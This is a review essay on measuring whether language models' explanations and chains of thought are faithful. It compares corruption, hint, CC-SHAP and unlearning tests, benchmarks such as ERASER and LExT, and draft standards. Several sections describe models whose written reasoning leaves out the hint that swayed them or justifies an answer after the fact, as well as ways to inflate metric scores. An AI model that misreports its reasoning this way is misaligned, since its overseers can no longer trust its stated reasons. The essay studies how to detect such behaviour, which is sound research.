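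Their alternative checks whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. If a model predicts that a picture supports "The dog is barking at the girl" and its explanation is that a dog is an animal, it should also predict that the picture supports "The animal is barking at the girl". This measure ranked the two sets of explanations correctly, with scores of 0.126 for the full input and −0.245 for the label alone, out of a maximum of 1.

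The method needs another language model to rewrite the sentence, and simple substitution can produce nonsense. Given the sentence "the boy is outside" and the explanation that tire swings are usually outside, it produces "the boy is a tire swing". The method also assumes that when a model finds a contradiction, fixing the conflict named in the explanation will make the sentence true. This can fail when the sentence contradicts the picture in two ways and a faithful explanation mentions only one.

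## Do the tests for language models' written reasoning agree?

Tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful often give conflicting results, sometimes for the same piece of reasoning. This is partly because the tests measure different things. But most of the tests also did little better than guessing when researchers built cases in which they knew whether the reasoning was faithful.

### Why the earlier scores don't fit

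Overlap scores need a human reference, and a chain of thought has none. A person's written solution to the same problem would only show how a person solves it. Chains of thought are also long. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, writes an average of 284 tokens per logic question, and larger reasoning models can write thousands. Simulatability doesn't help much either, because a chain of thought usually gives away the answer at the end.

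If a model explains its answer afterward, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may influence it, but the model may also have reached its answer from the question alone and written the chain to justify it. Researchers can investigate this by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for these tests because nobody has a record of the model's underlying reasoning, which makes all of them proxies. The paper also questions whether people could supply that standard by reading chains of thought, an objection Jacovi and Goldberg raised in 2020.

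### Corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues introduced four ways of corrupting a chain of thought in 2023, and Sun and colleagues used versions of all four in the FaithMATE study:

- Early answering: cut the chain off before it reaches the answer, and have the model answer immediately.
- Filler text: replace the whole chain with dots.
- Adding a mistake: put an error into the chain and let the model write the rest again. In FaithMATE, a helper model swaps one word for its opposite.
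- Paraphrasing: reword the first part without changing its meaning, and let the model continue.

In the tests that cut the chain short, replace it with filler or add mistakes, a changed answer counts as evidence of faithfulness because it suggests that the model relied on the chain. Paraphrasing keeps the chain's meaning, so in that test the answer should stay the same.

The original tests classify a chain of thought as either faithful or unfaithful, while newer versions measure how much probability the original answer loses when the chain is changed. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.90 after its full chain and 0.55 when a row of dots replaces the chain. The answer is still the most probable one, so the original test classifies the chain as unfaithful. The newer version scores the chain 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1.

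A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model's answer is independent of its written reasoning. The question may be easy enough to answer without reasoning, or the model may correct an inserted mistake and therefore keep its answer. High scores are ambiguous too, because a row of dots is unlike normal text and may change the answer for that reason alone, much as missing words do in deletion tests.

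### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge that. The score is the share of switches for which the chain of thought does so.

Unlike the corruption tests, this method gives researchers a known cause to look for, but it covers only that cause. Written reasoning that gives the professor's hint as a reason for the answer may still leave out everything else that influenced the model. The method also excludes questions where the hint had no effect.

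In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) warn against treating a chain of thought as unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. The model may have left things out because it had limited space, and what it did write can still describe part of its reasoning correctly. They recommend using corruption tests and other causal methods alongside hint tests.

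### Comparing the influential input words

CC-SHAP leaves the model's text unchanged. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and, separately, to the chain of thought. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions.

Suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the chain, the similarity is 0.98. If they contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is only 0.31, which suggests that the chain doesn't describe what drove the answer. A high score is weaker evidence that the chain is accurate, because a model can use the same words in different ways. For example, a chain could depend heavily on "not" and still misstate how the model used it.

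### Erasing a step from the model

Corrupting the chain of thought doesn't change the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. If a step states that friction slows a car, that fact can remain in the parameters after the sentence is removed. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase the information from the parameters.

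They split the chain into steps. For each step, they train a copy of the original model to make the step's main content words less likely. A second term in the training loss penalizes the copy for changing its behavior on unrelated text. They then ask the copy the original question. In the yes-or-no version, the chain is faithful if erasing at least one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues added a graded version, the share of steps whose erasure changes the answer. If two of five steps do, the graded score is 0.4 and the yes-or-no score is 1.

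This test can't detect an influence that the chain never mentions, because researchers erase only what the model wrote. It also works poorly for mathematics and code, where suppressing a number or an operator may damage unrelated calculations without removing the knowledge behind a particular step.

More fundamentally, the training may damage the model in other ways. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also affect the scores substantially. If so, a changed answer doesn't establish that the model needed the erased step.

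The tests also differ enormously in cost. These are the average times per question that Sun and colleagues measured on one A100 graphics processor:

| Test | What researchers change | Sign of faithfulness | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | End of the chain | Answer changes | 0.04 seconds |
| Filler text | Whole chain | Answer changes | 0.04 seconds |
| Adding a mistake | One step | Answer changes | 3.9 seconds |
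| Paraphrasing | Wording | Answer stays the same | 5.4 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | Nothing in the chain | Same input words matter | 5 minutes |
| Unlearning | Model's parameters | Answer changes | 20 minutes |

### Does training for one test improve the others?

Researchers have long known that different tests give conflicting results. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness. Most of the papers used only one test, and results from different papers were often incompatible.

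In FaithMATE, Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one test and then measured how they did on the others. If two tests measure the same thing, training for one should also improve results on the other. They trained models for the unlearning test and the four corruption tests, but not for CC-SHAP, which required too much compute to use in training.

The table shows the average change in each score on OpenBookQA, across the three models and both training methods.

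| Trained for | Early answering | Filler text | Adding a mistake | Paraphrasing | Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | +0.029 | +0.020 | −0.004 | −0.002 | +0.033 |
| Filler text | +0.030 | +0.018 | +0.011 | −0.003 | +0.040 |
| Adding a mistake | +0.023 | +0.013 | +0.036 | −0.019 | +0.010 |
| Paraphrasing | +0.023 | +0.020 | −0.005 | +0.009 | +0.021 |
| Unlearning | +0.022 | +0.020 | +0.003 | −0.019 | +0.048 |

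Training a model for one corruption test improved its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the tests had nothing in common and training had no general effect, about 36 of 72 would improve by chance. The OpenBookQA result is not far above chance, and it varied by model, with improvements in 18 of 24 cases for Llama3.1-8B, 14 for Qwen2.5-7B and 13 for Gemma3-4B.

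The early answering and filler text tests agree most closely, which makes sense because both remove text from the chain. The tests that add a mistake and paraphrase the reasoning seem to conflict. When models were trained for the mistake test, their paraphrasing scores fell in eight of 12 cases across the two datasets, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its reasoning may also react to harmless rewording. They inspected ten of the chains whose scores fell and found that the paraphrases had generally kept the meaning, so bad paraphrases probably didn't cause the drop. An ideal model would still pass both tests, because it would respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording.

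In the filler-text column, models improved slightly more after training for early answering, paraphrasing or unlearning than after training for filler text itself. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice with the questions, as with the accuracy gains described earlier, so it's hard to tell how far the tests measure the same thing.

Sun and colleagues also compared the tests that change the text with unlearning, which changes the parameters. Training for a corruption test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training for unlearning improved the text-based scores, which here include CC-SHAP, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. They conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target.

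That conclusion depends on a doubtful exclusion. The LogiQA figure leaves out one version of Llama3.1-8B because it did exceptionally badly on the text-based tests. According to the paper's appendix, only one of that version's five scores improved. Including it gives 24 of 30 on LogiQA as well, and 48 of 60 (80%) overall. The figure in the other direction is 83%, so the apparent advantage of unlearning disappears.

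The text-based and parameter-based tests also respond to different chains. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers listed the 20 largest improvements under each test. The list from the unlearning test shared only one to three entries with each list from the corruption tests, while the corruption lists overlapped much more with one another.

Some faithfulness scores improved even though the reasoning was poor. In one question, the model had to choose which brake pads would stop a car fastest. Before training, it reasoned that dry pads give the most friction and then chose wet ones. After training, it chose wet pads again, this time reasoning that water "acts as a bonding agent". Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The test worked as intended because the reasoning now leads to the answer, but the reasoning and the answer are both wrong.

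### When does a model mention a hint?

Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of FaithMATE because the results depend on how researchers decide that a chain acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, measured how much this matters. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 exam and science questions with five types of hint, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then applied three detectors to the same chains of thought:

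| Detector | Chains that acknowledge the hint |
| --- | --- |
| 38 search patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models if no pattern matches | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge | 69.7% |

The ranking of models by faithfulness also depends on the detector. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the patterns-and-vote method (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third with the same change of detector. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods give 94.8% and 74.8%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported 39%, although it used different prompts and another version of the model.

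The gap is largest for sycophancy hints, in which someone states an opinion. The patterns-and-vote method accepted 97.3% of these chains, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. Young explains that the search patterns only detect whether the hint is mentioned, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether it served as a reason for the answer. For example, a chain might begin "The professor suggested B, but let me check", go through some weak arguments, and arrive at B. This chain mentions the hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer.

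This distinction can't explain all of the disagreement. A chain that admits to relying on a hint must also mention it, so Claude Sonnet 4 should never accept a chain that the more lenient method rejects. By Young's counts, it did so 722 times, or in 7% of all cases, and at least one detector must have been wrong each time. Some of these errors may have occurred because the three voting models saw only the first 4,000 characters of a chain and missed a later mention. More than 2,000 disagreements went the other way, and nobody knows how many of those are errors, because Young had no human labels to check against.

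### Self-consistency

According to Sun and colleagues, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) found that existing tests often gave conflicting results on the same chains of reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, argued more generally that the tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. Two outputs can fit together even if different internal computations produced them.

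*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes a related distinction in a small artificial setting, where each problem has one reasoning step and one solution. Suppose the problem is 3 + 4 + 5, and the model writes the step 7 + 5 and the solution 12. The problem, step and solution are consistent, but the model may have calculated 12 directly from the problem. To check, researchers can replace the step with 8 + 5. A model that uses its written step will answer 13, while one that ignores it will still answer 12.

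By this standard, corruption tests are better than Parcalabescu and Frank's label suggests, because they alter the written reasoning and can show that the answer depends on it. They still don't show that the model used the reasoning the way a reader would assume.

### Testing the tests

The best way to check a faithfulness test is to try it on cases where we already know whether the explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by giving a model false facts. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version, so a good test should give it a higher score for that version.

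Each test's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would give 0.50. The table shows results for chains of thought from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step: Qwen | Multi-step: Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
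| Filler text | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

No test was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models, and on the multi-step questions none was significantly better with either model. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, but it never scored far above 0.50 on these tasks. The filler-text results are the most troubling, because a researcher who tried that test only on Qwen would have thought it quite good. On simple facts, it ranked the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with Qwen, but ranked the unfaithful one higher about 72% of the time with Gemma.

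The experiment also has weaknesses. In the main results, the researchers inserted the false facts through the prompt and supplied the explanations themselves, so the models were not explaining their own answers. The researchers also checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. For a fourth task, on analogies, this was true less than half the time, so the labels for that task are unreliable and the table omits it.

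They also concluded that graded scores are better than yes-or-no scores, but the calculation favors graded scores because it counts ties as failures. A yes-or-no test often ties, giving both explanations the same verdict. Suppose it ties on 90 of 100 pairs, is right on nine and wrong on one. It scores 0.09, although it was right on nine of the ten pairs it distinguished. The yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 on simple facts, which mostly shows that it rarely distinguished the two explanations.

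Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoided planted facts. They designed 13 tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate calculations must have taken place, and compared those calculations with the written reasoning. This gave them 3,066 labeled chains from ten models. (Marasović is also one of the creators of the unlearning test.)

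Most tests performed close to chance, gave one verdict far more often than the other, and got worse on longer chains. The best test for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, which means a randomly chosen faithful chain scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one 70% of the time. A different test was best for single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither test worked well across settings, and both were expensive to run.

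In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen et al. (2026) compared 11 methods for detecting unfaithful chains of thought and found that detection was harder with more advanced models and on questions that require specialized knowledge. Experts labeled the chains, so the results depend on whether people can recognize unfaithful reasoning by reading it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks relied on stand-ins for faithfulness, such as plausibility.

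### A ranking that came out backward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) list three requirements for a faithful chain of thought in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. The chain must contain enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and the answer must depend on the chain (necessity). They note that a chain can meet one requirement and fail another.

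One of their measures of necessity compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the chain:

KL-Nec = KL(p(answer | prompt, chain) ‖ p(answer | prompt))

A larger KL-Nec should mean that the model depends more on its chain. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives one of them a probability of 0.98 with the chain. KL-Nec is about 0.05 if that probability is 0.90 without the chain, and about 1.09 if it is 0.30.

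Jia and colleagues checked their measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on the measures based on entropy and gradients. But it scored as less faithful on KL-Nec, by a statistically significant margin, and they concluded that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own.

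KL-Nec may have been right, however. A chain that says "I'll go with the professor's answer" passes the hint test because it acknowledges the hint. But the hint is in the prompt, so the model could choose the same answer without the chain, and KL-Nec would be low. Acknowledging a hint is evidence that the chain is complete, whereas KL-Nec is meant to measure whether the chain is necessary. With only two models, the comparison can't distinguish a faulty measure from a real difference between completeness and necessity. It can't validate the other measures either, since each had a 50% chance of putting the two models in the right order by luck.

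### Several properties, or faulty tests?

Sun and colleagues think the results conflict because faithfulness consists of several related properties, each captured by different tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the tests themselves are flawed. Each explanation is probably correct for a different part of the evidence.

The example of the professor's answer shows that two valid tests can disagree about the same chain of reasoning. A test that checks for a mention of a hint can also disagree with one that checks for an admission of relying on it. There is no reason to expect such tests to agree, and an average of their scores would be meaningless.

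Differences in the properties the tests measure don't explain why the filler test favored faithful explanations in one model and unfaithful ones in another, or why unlearning shuffled text changes a score that should reflect one specific step. They also don't explain why 722 reasoning chains met the stricter standard for acknowledging a hint but failed the looser one.

The evidence so far is against the corruption tests as measures of faithfulness, because they can't distinguish the model's actual reason from one it didn't use, which a faithfulness test is supposed to do. A defender could reply that the benchmarks measure the wrong property, and this is fair if the tests are only meant to measure whether the answer depends on the chain. In the Rihanna example, the model can answer "no" without any written reasoning, so there is little dependence to detect.

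To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models in which they control each property independently. They could train four models, one for each combination of using or ignoring the chain and reporting or hiding hints. If the tests measure different properties, the filler test should identify the two models that use their chains, and the hint test should identify the two that report hints. Both results should hold on new tasks. A test that tracks neither property, or tracks one only in certain models, is faulty.

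Early answering and filler text agree fairly well, but they interfere with the chain in nearly the same way, so they may share the same flaws. It would be more informative if both agreed with a very different method, such as Jia's gradient measure, which leaves the text intact. Researchers could also run each test on material that should have no effect, such as an unrelated step for the unlearning test.

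Labels like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues are the most direct evidence available, but they exist only for tasks designed to reveal the model's intermediate calculations. A test could fail on those tasks and still work on ordinary questions, or the reverse. Some researchers instead compare the chain with the model's internal signals, which doesn't require special tasks. But the signals they select may cover only part of the computation, so a mismatch could mean either that the chain is unfaithful or that they chose the wrong signals.

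## What would a common evaluation standard need?

A common standard would need shared datasets, exact definitions, fixed formulas and evidence that the metrics work. Each existing attempt provides some of these.

### ERASER

ERASER, the 2019 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, is still the fullest attempt at a common standard for evaluating NLP rationales. They modeled it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that gave researchers a shared target and drove rapid progress in language models. ERASER puts seven datasets into one format, with an input, a correct label and a human rationale for each item. Its results tables show each system's task score beside its rationale scores.

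DeYoung and colleagues deliberately did not choose a main metric. They called their leaderboard a "results board" and said their metrics were not necessarily the best. They also released the test sets, partly because they didn't consider the choice of metrics settled. Benchmark creators often hide the test answers so that nobody can tune a system to them. Releasing the answers removes that protection but lets anyone try a new metric on the same items.

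In three of the datasets, annotators had often marked only some of the evidence for a label, so the researchers also paid for complete markings on at least part of the test data. Physicians did this work for a set of medical trial reports.

ERASER covers only extractive rationales. It leaves out the free-text explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI, so it can't score the kind of explanation that language models now give most often. It also gives overlap scores only to systems that select words. Methods that assign importance scores get deletion scores and the area under the precision-recall curve instead, so the two groups have only the task score in common.

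Even the baseline systems had to vary by dataset, because BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time. The average input has 16 tokens in e-SNLI and 4,761 in the medical trial reports.

Other researchers adopted the ERASER benchmark. Gurrapu and colleagues describe FiD-Ex, a 2021 question-answering system that was tested on it and improved on earlier work in both task accuracy and explanation scores. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still using ERASER's deletion scores, but sometimes with different formulas or under other names. A common standard should prevent these inconsistencies.

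### Comparing many metrics at once

Outside NLP, researchers have compared metrics on a much larger scale. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called LATEC, which applies 20 metrics to 17 methods for finding the important parts of an image or 3D object. With different models and datasets, this makes 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes, and three measure how simple an explanation is.

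The faithfulness metrics often disagree. On images, one attention-based method ranks first of 17 methods on three metrics and last on another. Its 11 ranks have a standard deviation of about 6, higher than the roughly 4.9 expected from ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17.

Klein and colleagues rank the methods on every metric and report the average rank and the spread. This is better than relying on one metric, but an average helps only if the metrics are valid and reasonably independent. On 3D volume data, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics give identical ranks for all 17 methods, so the average counts one result three times. Ranks 3 to 9 on these metrics also follow the order of the methods in the table, possibly because many scores were tied.

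Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are valid either. The three simplicity metrics agree almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because the metrics treat each pixel separately. A few scattered pixels can therefore count as simpler than one compact region that a person would understand immediately.

LATEC excludes language because language has its own explanation methods and metrics. It also compares methods only with one another, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

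### One score for everything

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility and faithfulness into a single trustworthiness score for free-text explanations. They tested six language models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on two medical datasets. The score is the harmonic mean

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

where P is plausibility and F is faithfulness, both from 0 to 1. Like e-ViL's combined score, it can't distinguish models with different faults. A model with P = 0.90 and F = 0.45 scores 0.60, and so does a model with the two values reversed, although the first is more likely to mislead a physician.

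Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness is based on similarity to an expert's explanation, adjusted for shared medical terms. Consistency is 1 minus the variance of that similarity over repeated or reworded prompts. It hardly distinguishes the models, which all score between 0.964 and 0.999. If four of five explanations have a similarity of 0.87 and the fifth is gibberish with 0.32, the variance is only 0.05 and consistency is still 0.95. With consistency this high, even a model with zero correctness would get a plausibility of almost 0.5.

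Faithfulness has three parts:

- Question answering: a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model says whether the explanation answers them.
- Counterfactual stability: the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model gets credit for switching.
- Contextual faithfulness: the researchers remove the words that the tested model named as important, and it gets credit for answering "Unknown".

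These are some of the results on QPain, a dataset about treating patients' pain:

| Model | Question answering | Counterfactual stability | Contextual faithfulness | Published faithfulness | Average of all three parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3 | 0.214 | 0.405 | 0.764 | 0.585 | 0.461 |
| MMed-Llama3 | 0.184 | 0.513 | 0.120 | 0.317 | 0.272 |
| Gemma | 0.177 | 0.468 | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
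| Meditron | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.589 | 0.192 | 0.259 |

According to the paper, faithfulness is the average of its three parts. But in 11 of 12 cases across the two datasets, the published value is the average of only the last two, apart from rounding. The exception, Meditron on QPain, fits neither calculation. Including all three parts would lower Llama3's overall LExT score on QPain from 0.66 to 0.57.

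Models can also score well on contextual faithfulness for the wrong reason. Shailya and colleagues note that Meditron tends to answer "Unknown" by default. A model that always did this would get full marks for contextual faithfulness and half marks for counterfactual stability, where a meaningless response counts as 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its faithfulness, calculated from these two parts, would be 0.75, higher than the 0.645 achieved by the best of the six models.

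Dhaini and colleagues took one of their two faithfulness tests from this work and found that such tests can disagree substantially.

### Formal standards

Standards bodies have so far produced more guidance on explanations than ways to measure them. In September 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC jointly published a technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It describes explanation methods and advises on when to use them, and includes a clause of about two pages on evaluating the explainability part of a system.

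The specification may be most useful for its vocabulary. In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC defined a rationale as the information on which a decision is actually based, and a justification as information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Most NLP papers use "rationale" for both. By the draft's definitions, the text that the post-hoc version of NILE shows would be a justification and not a rationale.

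The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the system's actual decisions match those an explanation leads to. NLP researchers call a similar measure "simulatability", but the draft uses that word for people's ability to work out the output in their heads. NLP researchers who adopted the draft's vocabulary would have to rename some of their scores.

The *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was still developing in mid-2026, is closer to a test. It will define mandatory and optional requirements for calling a system partially or fully explainable. The project began as the *Standard for XAI* (2021), with authorization until the end of 2025, and IEEE approved the project again in November 2025.

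In February 2024, IEEE also approved IEEE 2894, a guide to explainable AI that covers performance evaluation. IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised "measurable solutions" for evaluating explainability. According to another IEEE summary of the project, the measures concern accuracy, privacy and security. A system could do well on all three and still explain its decisions badly.

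*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, focuses largely on documentation, such as records of a system's purpose, its data sources and who is liable for it. This is useful for an audit, but a well-documented system can still give false reasons for its answers.

### What a standard should require

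Every score needs a name that specifies the property it measures. Otherwise, readers can mistake answer accuracy for explanation quality, or plausibility for faithfulness. Even "faithfulness" is too broad, since LExT uses it for a test of whether a model switches its answer when given a contrary explanation. That test partly measures how suggestible the model is, so "switches after a contrary explanation" would be a more accurate label, though a clumsier one.

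Papers should report prediction and explanation scores separately and jointly for the same items. If 80% of a model's answers are right and 60% of its explanations are good, the share of items with both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the separate scores don't show how often a user gets a right answer with a good reason. Counting the good and bad explanations for right answers, and doing the same for wrong answers, would give that figure. Shailya and colleagues couldn't provide these counts because they took accuracy figures from the models' documentation, which had none for one of the six models.

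A standard must also specify each formula, including its sign convention and cutoffs, and the software version used to compute it. This would prevent problems such as LExT's missing component, or a sufficiency score of 0.05 counting as excellent in one paper and terrible in another. A written formula may not be enough, so the standard should also include a few test cases with known results, to identify programs that use a different definition.

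Scores also need baselines. In ERASER's e-SNLI results, where lower sufficiency is better, attention weights have a sufficiency of 0.583 and random importance scores have 0.487. Without the random baseline, nobody could tell that attention did worse than chance. A human baseline shows how much methods could improve. Researchers should also include a trivial strategy, such as always answering "Unknown", since a random baseline would not have exposed LExT's weakness to that strategy.

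Before using a metric, researchers should test it on cases where they know the true reason for the output. Otherwise, the metric may score unfaithful explanations higher than faithful ones, as the filler-text test did with one of two models. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) describes such a test for images, using an artificial classifier whose correct explanations can be derived from its design. Two popular methods were good at finding pixels that counted towards a class but had poor precision for pixels that counted against it, a difference that a single combined score could have hidden.

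This check needs more than one model. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight attribution methods on six types of image model and four datasets. The methods' rankings often changed with the evaluation settings but were very consistent between checkpoints (saved versions) from the same training run. Repeating a test on a later checkpoint may therefore add little, so researchers should validate metrics on models that differ more.

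Someone should also try to raise each score without improving the explanations, and publish the results. Hsia and colleagues did this with a wrapper that inflated deletion scores but left every rationale unchanged. Hiding the test answers would not have prevented this, because the wrapper doesn't use them. Developers who train a model to do well on one metric should evaluate it with another that wasn't used in training.

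Papers should report sample sizes and margins of error, so that readers don't mistake chance differences for progress. In the e-SNLI study, chance might explain the 14-point gap between the explanation scores of the two explain-then-predict networks. To detect a difference that large 80% of the time, researchers would need to grade about 180 explanations per network. Papers should also report how often graders agree and how much results vary between training runs.

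Finally, some evaluation has to involve the people the explanations are for. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, give the example of someone who reads an explanation of why a claim is misleading, finds it plausible and faithful, and still shares the claim. If the explanation was meant to slow the spread of misinformation, it has failed despite its good scores.

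User studies are expensive, and researchers must repeat them for every new system. Schlegel and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as training metrics on human judgments, or posting explanations under misleading tweets and measuring how far the tweets spread. They warn that trained metrics may learn shortcuts of their own. In the tweet experiments, a persuasive false explanation might do as well as a true one.

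### A one-page report for e-SNLI

The table applies these requirements to two of Camburu and colleagues' networks, predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict with attention. The margins of error are 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes. Those for explanations are slightly too wide because graders could give partial credit.

| Item | Predict, then explain | Explain, then predict, with attention |
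| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 83.96% ± 0.7 | 81.71% ± 0.8 |
| Property graded | Correctness of the explanation | Correctness of the explanation |
| Correct explanations, correctly labeled items | 34.68% ± 10 | 64.27% ± 10 |
| Correct explanations, wrongly labeled items | Empty | Empty |
| Correct label and correct explanation | About 29% | About 53% |
| Human explanations, same grading rules | About 90% | About 90% |
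| Explanations written without the premise | 6.83% | 6.83% |
| Items read for grading | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement between graders | Empty | Empty |
| Faithfulness | Empty | Empty |
| Gain for an observer predicting the output | Empty | Empty |
| Check of the grading on known cases | Empty | Empty |
| Attempt to game the grading | Empty | Empty |
| Study with intended users | Empty | Empty |

The filled cells are enough to compare the networks. The second network's label accuracy is about two points lower, but it is much more likely to give a correct label with a correct explanation. The first network is the better choice for someone who only needs labels, and the second is probably better for someone who will read the explanations. Both score far above the network that never saw the premise and far below people.

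Some of the empty faithfulness cells are more informative than others. The second network's label depends on its explanation by design, but the part that generates the explanation could still choose a label by a shortcut and then generate an argument for it. The table should therefore record the design, but not as a faithfulness score.

Some of the empty cells would be easy to fill. The 100 items include about 20 that each network labeled incorrectly, and a second person could grade all 100 in a day or so. An observer test would need only the existing outputs and a model to act as the observer. A faithfulness score would be much harder, since researchers would first need a test that works on free-text explanations from these networks.

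### Should there be a single standard?

One objection to a single standard is that people want explanations for different purposes. The ISO/IEC specification gives examples: developers want to find bugs, users want to know how much to rely on a system, and companies need to show that they comply with the law. A developer may need a faithful explanation that customers could not follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that no single form of explanation or metric is enough for every task.

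A fixed standard also encourages gaming. Schlegel and colleagues argue that a popular benchmark for one metric will lead to systems optimized for that metric. The risk is greater for explanations than for answers, because a wrong answer is usually easy to spot once the correct one is known, while an unfaithful explanation can still look good.

Standards can also become outdated. If the field had made ERASER compulsory in 2019, researchers would have had to keep reporting how well models select words even after models began writing chains of thought.

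These are good arguments against a single score, but not against a shared reporting format. The e-SNLI table doesn't combine its rows into a total, and readers can use the rows that suit their purpose. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly propose a shared core of technical metrics and a second layer of validation for each field. A hospital and a bank could then use the same definition of sufficiency but test their explanations with different people. Researchers could add new rows as new forms of explanation appear.

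Authors could still misuse a shared format by filling in only the flattering rows, and readers would probably rank systems by whichever column was easiest to compare. Requiring authors to show the empty cells would at least make omissions visible. Authors could meet several of the requirements now with little extra work, including specific names, exact formulas, baselines and sample sizes. But a standard should not yet set a pass mark for faithfulness, because no existing test has proved reliable enough across models and tasks.
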